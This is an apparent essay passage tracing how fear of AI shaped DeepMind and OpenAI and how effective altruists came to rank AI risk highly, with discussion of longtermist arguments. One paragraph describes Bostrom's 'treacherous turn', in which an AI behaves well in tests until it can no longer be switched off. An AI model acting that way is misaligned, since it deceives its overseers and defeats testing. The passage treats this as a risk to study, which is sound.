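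Tallinn has said that he took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, although writers sometimes credit him, alongside Thiel, with getting the company started. By his account, his investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. He also became a director, as LCFI's *Jaan Tallinn* notes. He later invested in Anthropic too. He told Edge that he had grown "much more calm" because he knew AI developers and thought they meant well. This may have been good judgement, or it may have been the effect of having friends in the industry.

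I can only guess, but without the Summit, DeepMind would probably have started later and with less money. Legg and Hassabis already had their plan and would have kept looking for funding. But few investors in 2010 would pay for an attempt at human-level AI, least of all in London, where the two founders meant to work.

### Google's promises

By 2013 Hassabis was spending half his time in California asking for money, and he hated it. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis sounded out Mark Zuckerberg and turned him down because Zuckerberg didn't seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $400 million. Google's main attraction, according to LessWrong's review, was a credible promise of enough computing power, so accepting the lower offer is poor evidence that Hassabis put safety before money.

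The conditions of DeepMind's sale to Google are better evidence of its founders' fears about AI. DeepMind made Google promise to set up an AI ethics board, and Hassabis said in 2015 that Google had also agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence work. Suleyman pressed hardest for the board. Hassabis wanted it because he didn't fully trust a large corporation with what might become the most powerful technology in history.

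The board held a tense meeting at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, attended by Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Both men heard DeepMind's plans and then backed a rival, OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him. Millicosm's review calls the plan "a complete failure" because the committee no longer exists, Google has completely absorbed DeepMind, and the merged group sells military technology to the government. It is hard to disagree. When the founders sold the company, they gave up most of their power to make Google keep its promises.

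Hassabis had also counted on there being only one serious project. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its belief in a "singleton", meaning here a single team that reaches superintelligence first and so can take its time over safety. He imagined elite scientists working in seclusion, inspired by the Manhattan Project and *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted child who commands a war from a space station. OpenAI's founding ended that hope. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the remaining reasons to go slowly made much less commercial sense, and Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" five months after the release.

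### What Hassabis and Legg say now

Hassabis gives mixed verdicts on how things turned out. In June 2026 he told an interviewer at Stanford GSB (2026) that the broad arc of DeepMind's plan had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps". But according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with his biographer, Hassabis told Mallaby he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward, because competition with China makes it hard for anyone to slow down alone. LessWrong's reviewer doubts this excuse, since Mallaby's history shows Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI starting the race for reasons unrelated to China.

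In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He told staff that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most mental work, was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. His successor runs DeepMind day to day without the title of chief executive and reports to Google's head, Sundar Pichai, so DeepMind now has even less of the autonomy its founders bargained for. In October Hassabis forecast AGI in two or three years, down from his earlier forecast of three to five. He added that winning meant helping humanity to bring it in safely, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), in *«Це вже скоро»*.

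Legg's views have changed very little. In late 2025 he still gave even odds of a minimal form of AGI by 2028, the year he had named in 2011. In September 2026 DeepMind opened an institute to study what should follow AGI, including safety and how to share the gains of growth, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. The same week Legg warned that AI development must not get ahead of safety, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS's *DeepMind共同創辦人警告AI發展不能超越安全 籲審慎看待AGI*.

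### Rationalist influence, and how little came from effective altruism

Yudkowsky clearly caused Tallinn's worry, or at least brought it on years earlier than it would otherwise have come. Tallinn might have found Bostrom or Rees instead, but by his own account he hadn't.

Legg's case is less certain. He was arguing with Yudkowsky online by 2008, and he won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Both facts connect him to Yudkowsky's circle, but he was writing a thesis on superintelligence at the time, and someone with that interest would have sought them out anyway. He did not say in the 2011 interview who had first alarmed him. Hassabis probably learned much of the argument from Legg, who brought him to the Summit, though his idea of saving the world from a secret base owes at least as much to science fiction.

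Effective altruists can't have started any of these worries. They later influenced DeepMind mostly through its staff, as 80,000 Hours recommended jobs in AI safety and some researchers from Bostrom's institute in Oxford went to work at the company. They may well have changed what DeepMind studied, but by then its founders had been talking about extinction for years, and Tallinn had already tried to persuade GiveWell to take the risk seriously.

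## Elon Musk and Sam Altman

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, invested in DeepMind and later helped found its main rival, OpenAI. Sam Altman proposed the new lab to him while running Y Combinator, which funds young technology companies. By early 2015 both men had read Bostrom and were warning that AI could end the human race. They also feared that Google would own AI, and that fear shaped OpenAI more than the fear of extinction did.

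### Musk's talks with Hassabis

Musk met Demis Hassabis in 2012, and Hassabis later visited him at the SpaceX factory. Two accounts of their conversation differ on who warned whom about AI. In Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, Musk explained that a colony on Mars would let humanity survive a world war or an asteroid strike, and Hassabis added intelligent machines to the list of threats. Musk was silent for almost a minute, then decided that Hassabis might be right. In Maureen Dowd's 2017 *Vanity Fair* article, Musk offered Mars as a refuge from rogue AI, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow people there.

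If Isaacson is right, the worry about AI reached Musk from Yudkowsky's circle through Legg and Hassabis, since Legg had taken Hassabis to the Singularity Summit two years earlier, but in Dowd's account Musk was already worried. No effective altruist appears in either account.

Musk put about $5 million into DeepMind. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he made such investments to keep an eye on AI, which might be dangerous, rather than for the return. He had already tried to stop Google from buying the company. According to Isaacson, he tried to raise money to buy DeepMind himself and told Hassabis that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, should not control the future of AI.

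### *Superintelligence* and its readers

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014. It opens with a fable about sparrows who go looking for an owl's egg, hoping to raise an owl that will help them build nests, before any of them has worked out how to tame one. Most of the book is a much drier discussion of how people might build a superintelligence, how fast it might gain power and why the obvious methods of controlling it could fail.

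One of his arguments, the "treacherous turn", still worries people who test AI systems. An AI with goals its makers would dislike has a reason to behave well until they can no longer switch it off. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of good goals, and that evidence gets weaker as the system gets better at recognising a test.

In early August Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at MIT that people developing AI were "summoning the demon". Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking voiced similar fears, and *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes all three to persuade lay readers that serious people worry about AI. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) reviewed the book favourably for the academic journal *Futures*. He later worked at OpenAI. Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Andrew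 Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Musk described his fear of AI on CNBC a month before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, so the book can't have started that fear. It gave him an argument from an Oxford philosopher that he could recommend to others. One could call *Superintelligence* an EA book because of Bostrom's ties to the movement, but most of its ideas are older than the movement.

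### Puerto Rico, the $10 million and EA Global

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in Puerto Rico on the first weekend of 2015. It then published an open letter with more than 150 initial signatories, including Hawking, Musk, DeepMind's founders and Peter Norvig of Google. In four paragraphs, the signatories asked for research to make AI robust and beneficial, without mentioning extinction. A twelve-page annex listed problems to study. Some were ordinary, such as whether a self-driving car should accept a small chance of a major accident to avoid a likely minor one.

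Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wanted wording that both pessimists and their critics could accept. He got signatures from people like Oren Etzioni, who thought the press was hurting the field's reputation by dwelling on doom. A signature on this letter is therefore poor evidence that the person who signed it feared for humanity.

In January 2015, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the yearly budgets of Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's at about $1 million each, so Musk's gift was roughly five times what the two best-known groups together spent in a year. The first round of grants gave $7 million to 37 projects. Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million, so in 2015 effective altruists were following Musk's lead in funding this research.

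Musk spoke that summer at EA Global, the movement's main conference, held at Google's campus in Mountain View. He sat on a panel about AI with Bostrom, Nate Soares and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Dylan Matthews of Vox, who attended, worried that talk of AI was crowding out concern for the global poor. By the time the organisers invited Musk, he had been warning about AI in public for a year and had already paid for a research programme, so his appearance is better evidence that effective altruists wanted him involved than that they had shaped his views.

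Seven years later, MacAskill was promoting *What We Owe the Future*, his book on longtermism, and Musk shared the announcement, writing "This is a close match for my philosophy." People who want to tie Musk to the movement often quote this. Taken literally, it means that MacAskill's views resemble ones Musk already held, and the dates support that reading. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, when MacAskill was fifteen, to help humanity survive by settling other planets. MacAskill did text Musk in March 2022, offering to introduce him to Sam Bankman-Fried, who was interested in buying Twitter. MacAskill may have helped Musk express his view better, but nothing suggests that MacAskill changed it.

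### Altman's essays

Altman published two essays on the subject in early 2015. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely to strike but less likely to kill everyone.

Altman's argument was mostly the standard one. He wrote that a machine could wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, much as a person washing their hands kills bacteria without bearing them ill will. As a student, he had worked in Stanford's AI lab and seen programs reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He wrote that self-improving software might seem to progress slowly for years and then "go vertical". He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic.

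The parts of the essay that are Altman's own are weaker. He suggests that nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations because machines might wipe out their makers. But the machines themselves would then be visible, so he has to add that they decide "for some reason" to make themselves undetectable.

In the second essay, Altman called for regulation. He wanted governments to monitor the most advanced projects, to require safeguards such as keeping self-improving software on computers cut off from the internet, and to fund safety research. He thanked the people who had read his drafts, including Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, and "especially" Dario Amodei. This is the earliest good evidence of an effective altruist advising the future head of an AI company about the danger. Karnofsky may have affected what Altman proposed, but this doesn't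 show that he caused Altman's worry, since Altman had already decided to write the essay before anyone commented on a draft.

Altman has since given most of the credit to Yudkowsky. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding and was "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Altman may have exaggerated, since he was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who thinks that such companies will kill everyone. But Yudkowsky did help DeepMind find funding, and Muehlhauser's help with the essays shows that Altman knew Yudkowsky's colleagues before OpenAI existed.

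Altman has been much more critical of effective altruism. In November 2023, the month OpenAI's board briefly dismissed him, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he had called it an "incredibly flawed movement". FTX had collapsed a year earlier, and few executives had anything to gain by praising effective altruism. The remark reveals little about who influenced him in 2015. The evidence from that year points to Bostrom and to Yudkowsky's institute, with Karnofsky in a minor role.

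### A lab that wasn't Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had considered whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In the email, which opens the collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit. In June he suggested that five people should govern it: himself, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funded Open Philanthropy. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

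Altman's reasoning is hard to rebut if one accepts that nobody can stop AI, but every rival can use the same reasoning. A founder who distrusts OpenAI can say that AI is coming anyway and that someone other than Altman should build it first, and each new lab then makes the technology harder to stop.

Musk gave a different account in 2026, when he testified that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "speciesist". According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), Musk had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said that would be fine so long as the AI survived. This is successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Musk had a legal interest in this account, but Tegmark had described the same quarrel, including the insult, in a 2017 book, so it almost certainly took place. It would explain why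 Musk feared Google in particular. His claim in court that he "came up with the idea" fits the emails less well, since Altman wrote to him with the plan.

Musk was soon committed, writing in November 2015 that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". He first wanted to call the lab Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Altman planned a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members, that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises the court exhibits that contain these emails. OpenAI opened on 11 December with Musk and Altman as co-chairs and Ilya Sutskever, whom Musk had helped hire away from Google, leading the research.

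### Why other pessimists objected to openness

OpenAI's founders promised to spread AI as widely as possible. In an interview about the launch, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that most people are good and can together contain the occasional Dr. Evil, and that many AIs would likewise hold the bad ones in check. A single AI far more powerful than the rest, he argued, would leave everyone helpless if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

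Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many rationalists read, quoted the interview and replied to it within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which the Future of Life Institute reposted. The essay compares the plan to preventing one country from monopolising nuclear weapons by posting every household instructions for building one. A bomb would explode during construction unless its builder got everything right, and everyone would be dead within a week. Altman worried about who would use a superintelligence, but Alexander doubted that anyone could control one. He would be glad if even Dr. Evil could, because that would mean somebody had solved the hardest part of the problem.

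Alexander also argued that openness could leave too little time for safety work. Suppose a careful lab is two years ahead of a careless one and needs eighteen months to make its system safe. If it keeps its methods secret, it can do the safety work and still finish first. If it publishes them, the careless lab may be only three months behind, and the careful one must skip most of the safety work or lose. In a later academic paper, Bostrom also argued that openness about AI's capabilities could make the race closer near the end.

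All this assumes that a careful lab is in front and deserves the lead. Musk thought Google's lab was in front, and he didn't trust it. Openness makes sense if the main fear is that one company will control AI, but it is dangerous if the main fear is that nobody will be able to control it. Alexander and Bostrom feared a loss of control, and so in theory did Altman, who had written about it that February.

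On 2 January 2016 Hassabis sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay, with a warning that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous". OpenAI hid the sender's name when it released the email in 2024, but a trial document in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows it. Hassabis had an obvious interest in discouraging a competitor, though he may also have believed the warning.

Sutskever answered within the hour. He accepted that if AI went from human level to far beyond it very quickly, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had a lot of hardware. He proposed that the lab become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing it was the right strategy for now, if only for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup." Less than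 a month after the lab's launch, its founders had privately conceded much of Alexander's case. That spring Greg Brockman, another founder, gave *Wired* a milder version, writing that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. In 2023 Sutskever told The Verge that they had been "flat out" wrong to think they should open-source powerful AI.

### What the 2026 trial added

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 after the other founders refused him control of a planned for-profit company. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and ended on 18 May, when nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge agreed and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer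 announced an appeal. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The judge limited what an expert could say about extinction, and remarked that it was "ironic" for Musk to be building a company in the same field despite the risk.

The emails are more useful to a historian than the verdict. People have less reason to pose in private messages than in interviews, and Musk's are full of real alarm. He wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and in December 2018 that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis". But he writes far more about Demis Hassabis winning than about a machine escaping human control. According to AI Directory, Brockman testified that Musk had once asked over dinner whether Hassabis was evil.

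By 2017 Musk's colleagues had begun to worry that he posed the same danger. Brockman and Sutskever reminded him that OpenAI aimed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and warned him against a structure that would let him become the dictator.

The exhibits contain one notable link to effective altruism. That September Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, told him Altman had said that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy had made its grant earlier that year. The account is third-hand, but it suggests that an effective altruist tried to use money to influence OpenAI's structure. It is not evidence of where the founders' fear of AI came from.

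### Whether they acted on the worry

In 2015 Musk, who feared AI, funded safety research when almost nobody else would, and then helped fund OpenAI, a nonprofit lab. He gave OpenAI about $38 million, less than he had promised. He had insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment, because a smaller figure would sound "hopeless" next to Google's spending, and had said he would cover whatever others didn't.

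He also changed his mind about what safety required. He told the jury that the people building AGI should not need to make money, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). But in December 2016 he had written that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been "the wrong move", since it lacked urgency and DeepMind was moving fast. In early 2018 he wanted to build OpenAI up through Tesla. In March 2023 he set up a for-profit AI company, xAI, and about two weeks later he signed an open letter asking every lab to pause work on the most powerful systems for six months.

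OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk worried about safety mainly when someone else was in charge. Someone who sincerely feared AI might also want control of it, if he thought everyone else was reckless. But xAI, which Musk does control, does not on the whole look like the work of someone who thinks carelessness could kill everyone. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual safety report, and researchers at rival companies publicly criticised it. Axios lists racist posts and sexual images of children among the things xAI's chatbot has produced. When Musk was asked in court about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the report a lab publishes on a model's risks, he asked why it would be a card. In his favour, he backed a 2024 California bill, which OpenAI opposed, that would have made developers of the largest models, including xAI, test them for catastrophic risks.

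Altman's record is harder to interpret because he never claimed that the danger was a reason to stop. In June 2015, while planning the lab, he said publicly that AI would probably end the world, but that "there'll be great companies" before then. That month he emailed Musk that safety should be a "first-class requirement", and proposed waiting until the lab was under way to release their planned letter on regulating AI.

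Altman did ask for regulation later, when OpenAI had more to lose from it. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models, and he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before companies released such models would be "disastrous". His forecasts had also become more optimistic. Just before his dismissal in 2023 he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and in a short 2024 blog post on AI's future the only downside he named was upheaval in the labour market. He may simply have changed his mind, since language models turned out to be easier to direct than the machines Bostrom had imagined. But each change also suited OpenAI, which needed investors and wanted to release its products quickly. Altman has not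 explained which of his 2015 arguments he now thinks is wrong.

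## How effective altruists came to rank AI risk among their first causes

In November 2015, a month before OpenAI launched, respondents to effective altruism's own survey still ranked global poverty far above AI. By 2024 they rated the two about equally. AI rose because more members had accepted an argument that philosophers, mostly in Oxford, had been developing since 2003, and because advanced AI had begun to seem much closer, not because bednets had become less cost-effective.

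The argument and the movement developed at the same university, partly in the same offices. Nick Bostrom had run the Future of Humanity Institute since 2005, and Toby Ord did research there while also running Giving What We Can. By mid-2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead had been research director of Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell, was on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and had just become a fellow of Bostrom's institute, according to *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser, 2013), an interview for Yudkowsky's institute.

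Other members had probably come across the worry about AI before they joined. *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Cundy, 2016) found that a fifth of respondents had first heard of the movement on Yudkowsky's site, LessWrong, more than from any other source. At this stage effective altruists were mostly adopting the worry from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's circles.

They were also easy to persuade because they already held most of the premises. Singer had argued that a child's distance from the giver makes no moral difference, and it is easy to extend that argument to the child's date of birth. Some economists discount future well-being. Even at 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/21,000 of a life today. Nearly all moral philosophers reject such discounting. Anyone who agrees with them and multiplies each benefit by its probability will find that a very large future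 accounts for most of the total.

### From "Astronomical Waste" to strong longtermism

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost because humanity has not yet settled space. He assumed that each of the about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could support ten billion people, for a total of 10²³ people at a time. Dividing by the three billion or so seconds in a century gives more than ten trillion potential lives lost for each second of delay.

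Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, even though the argument so far seems to favor building everything as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a decade's delay would lose a tiny share of the total, whereas extinction would lose all of it. If people have a billion years to use, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would make up for ten million years of delay. His rule for utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, was "Minimize existential risk!"

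Bostrom's paper gives a reason to care enormously about anything that might end humanity, but the argument doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Readers had to learn from other work, including Bostrom's own, that AI might be such a threat.

Utilitarians are a minority among moral philosophers, and Beckstead (2013) tried to reach the same conclusion from a broader set of assumptions in his dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. He argued that what matters most, in expectation, is how our descendants develop over millions of years or longer. Extinction would end that development, and a permanent tyranny would also ruin it. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an outline of the dissertation, he explained that existential risk comes first for someone who adds up benefits across people and is neutral about risk. For someone who relaxes those conditions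 much, health in poor countries becomes more pressing.

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) presented the argument to general readers and estimated the size of each danger. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one from AI that its makers fail to align at 1 in 10. He gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each, and an asteroid or comet 1 in a million. These were his own careful judgements, and he warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. Even so, he ranked AI well above every other risk. Ord was also a founder of Giving What We Can and had pledged much of his income to people in poor countries, so members who had joined to fund bednets had reason to take his estimates seriously.

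A year later MacAskill, the other founder, and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves gave the argument its most rigorous form in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021). They defend strong longtermism, the view that improving the far future is the top moral priority, not just a key one. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the next hundred years or so.

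Greaves and MacAskill answer the objection that the effects of most actions fade by looking for conditions that last extremely long once the world has entered them. Extinction is one, since humans won't evolve a second time. Rule by a superintelligence could be another, because software can copy itself and need never die. The ruler might be a machine pursuing its own goal, or one that a dictator had built to enforce his ideology forever. If people can now make the worse outcomes a little less likely, the benefit will last.

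They then compare how many lives $100 can save. At $4,000 a life, $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives. Their most cautious estimate of the number of future people is 100 trillion, or ten billion a century for a million years. On that estimate, $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003 lives and $100 spent on preparing for pandemics saves 0.02, both fewer than bednets. The same amount spent on reducing the risk from AI saves 100 lives.

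"The Case for Strong Longtermism" ranks AI safety above the other causes it compares, but on the weakest evidence. NASA's asteroid survey had a known cost and a known yield, while Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI safety. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which is cautious, since the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers was 5%. They also assume that a well-spent billion dollars would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. They justify this mainly by how few people were working on the problem. In 2020 the only large foundation in the field was spending under $30 million a year on it.

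### A billion dollars for nets or for AI

If bednets save one life for every $5,000, a donor with $1 billion could save 200,000 people by buying them. If the same money spent on AI safety would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save, in expectation, 8,000 of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, and nets would do 25 times as much good. But if the donor also counts 100 trillion future people, the same reduction in risk would save 100 million people in expectation, and AI safety would do 500 times as much good as nets.

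If the billion dollars cut the risk by one in ten thousand, it would save 800,000 living people in expectation, four times as many as the nets, without counting future generations. The break-even point is a cut of one in 40,000, because 8 billion divided by 40,000 is 200,000. Longtermism strengthens the case for AI safety in either direction, but the case depends on it only when the cut is smaller than the break-even point.

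On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a 1% cut in a 0.1% risk is a reduction of one in 100,000, which saves 80,000 living people, fewer than the nets save. If the risk is 10%, as Ord estimates, the same 1% cut is a reduction of one in 1,000 and saves 8 million living people, forty times as many as the nets. That comparison is too favorable to AI work, since Ord's figure covers a whole century and includes catastrophes that leave survivors, and since a child saved from malaria has more years ahead than the average adult. Even so, two donors who agree about everything in ethics can disagree about which option saves more living people because one thinks AI is a hundred times more dangerous.

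Fear of AI is therefore poor evidence that someone is a longtermist. A founder who thinks AI may kill everyone within twenty years has enough reason to fear it because it threatens people he already knows. When Tallinn wants to alarm an audience, he asks about their children rather than the distant future.

### Whether people who don't exist yet count

On a person-affecting view of ethics, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist are not worse off for it, so the 100 trillion are left out of the calculation and the donor is again comparing 8,000 with 200,000.

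Bostrom had considered the person-affecting view in 2003. On that view, sudden extinction would cost each living person about 40 years of life, which he considered very important but not dominant, like poverty and disease. But he added that if there is even a small chance that people now alive could live to enjoy a far more advanced civilisation, perhaps for billions of years, they have a huge stake in its arriving soon. A person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh safety against speed, because people die of old age in the meantime.

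Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI is unlike an asteroid. A superintelligence that took over might fill the galaxy with other minds, and a dictator might want a great many subjects. A vast population would exist either way, and how well it would live matters even to someone who sees no value in creating extra happy people. Mogensen's *What does the future ask of us?* considers a related view, that adding a happy life makes the world no better but adding a miserable one makes it worse. The far future can still matter most on that view, since it might contain an enormous amount of misery.

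These replies rescue longtermism but make extinction much less central, because if everyone dies, nobody is left to live badly. The reply about AI also works only if machines can have good or bad lives, and then a successionist can say that a takeover by happy machines is no loss. MacAskill himself now puts more weight on the quality of the future. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that people should try to greatly improve the futures in which humanity survives, as well as trying to survive.

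### Tiny probabilities and ignorance

A donor can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times more, but almost certainly no one will be saved and the thousand will die. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always requires such gambles. Longtermists seem to face the same charge when they choose a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone over helping children with malaria.

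Ignoring very small probabilities has strange results. The donor could start with a sure benefit, swap it for one that is slightly less likely but far larger, and keep making such swaps. Each swap looks sensible, but after enough of them the donor is left with a one-in-a-trillion chance of an enormous benefit. To avoid this, the donor must at some step turn down a vastly larger benefit because it is slightly less likely. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, another philosopher, worked this out in 2020, and Greaves and MacAskill take it as a sign that avoiding fanaticism may have unacceptable consequences.

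Greaves and MacAskill also deny that the probabilities are so small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet. They estimate that a billion dollars spent on AI has a one-in-100,000 chance of success, which is ten times the cyclist's risk. This is a good answer for governments and billionaires. But at the same rate, a $10,000 donation buys one chance in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that people rarely act on such odds in ordinary life. They count fanaticism among the weakest points in their case.

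Another objection is that people are clueless about the long-run effects of their actions. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have spent their money on spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never thought of science. Today's longtermists may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that donors can only go by what people know now, and that unforeseeable effects cancel out when they are as likely to be good as bad. They say the effects of safety research don't cancel out this way, because people do it to make AI safer, and it would be "overly pessimistic" to think it no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

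People who feared AI probably brought it closer in two cases. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind's founders find their first major investor, and Musk and Altman helped start a race by setting up OpenAI. A defender of longtermism can reply that bednets have unforeseeable effects too, and that someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years is at least not guessing about the year 3000. That is fair, but it supports protecting living people more than it supports longtermism.

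### Thorstad's criticism of the estimates

David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at the same Oxford institute as Greaves, disputes how many future people a donor can expect to save, even if all of them count morally. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that the usual estimates do not separate the risk in one period from the risk over the whole future, and do not account for the other dangers humanity would still face or for changes in population. For instance, birth rates fall as countries get richer, so the population may shrink instead of growing to fill the available space.

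The 100 trillion figure assumes ten billion people a century for 10,000 centuries. For humanity to have even odds of lasting that long, the risk of extinction must average about 1 in 14,000 per century, and Ord puts the existential risk in this century at 1 in 6. If every century were that dangerous and every catastrophe were an extinction, a humanity that survived this century could expect to last about six centuries in all, including this one, with 60 billion people in them. A donor who cut this century's risk by one in a million would then save an expected 60,000 people, not 100 million, and would again do more good by paying for nets.

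Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that preventing one catastrophe is worth less if the risk to humanity stays very high, because another would probably soon follow. Yet people who believe humanity faces very high risks usually take that as a reason to spend more on reducing them.

Longtermists can avoid this conclusion by supposing that risk is high now and will soon become very low. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis and argues in *High risk, low reward* that it has little support. Humanity might become safe by spreading to other planets, or by building a superintelligence that protects it, but nobody has shown that either would work. Longtermists don't need much confidence in the hypothesis, though. If there is a 1% chance that getting through this century leads to the full 100 trillion lives, the one-in-a-million cut in risk is worth a million lives, five times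 as many as the nets save. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog also rejects Thorstad's conclusion.

"Mistakes" is a strong word for disagreements about how risk and population will change. But Thorstad is right that anyone who uses the figure of 100 trillion has already assumed a very safe future, and that assumption needs an argument. His criticism doesn't affect the case based on people alive today. If a billion dollars can cut the risk by one in ten thousand, it still saves 800,000 of them in expectation. Neither side has much evidence on whether it can.

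### How members' rankings moved

*What Cause(s) Do You Support?* (Gaensbauer, 2015) lists 579 votes for poverty and 332 for AI risks in the 2014 survey, which let respondents support several causes. A year later, 37% named poverty as the top priority. McCormick reported that poverty still led AI by 41% to 16% in 2017, but that the share who wanted the movement to spend nothing on AI had dropped from about 16% to 6%. Around San Francisco, 63% rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 45% elsewhere. Members' donations shifted more slowly. In both 2015 and 2016 they gave by far the most to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets.

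These totals don't show whether existing members changed their minds or new members arrived with different views. Hurford and Barnett (2017) therefore matched 184 people who had answered in both 2015 and 2017. About 36 had raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 had demoted it, a net gain of 29, while poverty had a net loss of 8. So some members had changed their minds by 2017, as had Karnofsky, the sceptic of 2011. But the comparison leaves out anyone who quit, and in 2019 disagreement about causes was the second most common reason respondents gave for losing interest in the movement.

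In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42% of respondents said they had switched causes since joining the movement, and most of those had started with global poverty. Poverty was still the most popular single cause, but when respondents had to pick one broad area, the largest share, 41%, picked the long-term future.

Rethink Priorities notes in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that global health and poverty dominated the early surveys. In the 2024 survey, 35% of respondents called AI a top priority, and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. Asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals. Highly engaged members gave 39% to longtermist causes, while less engaged members gave 30%.

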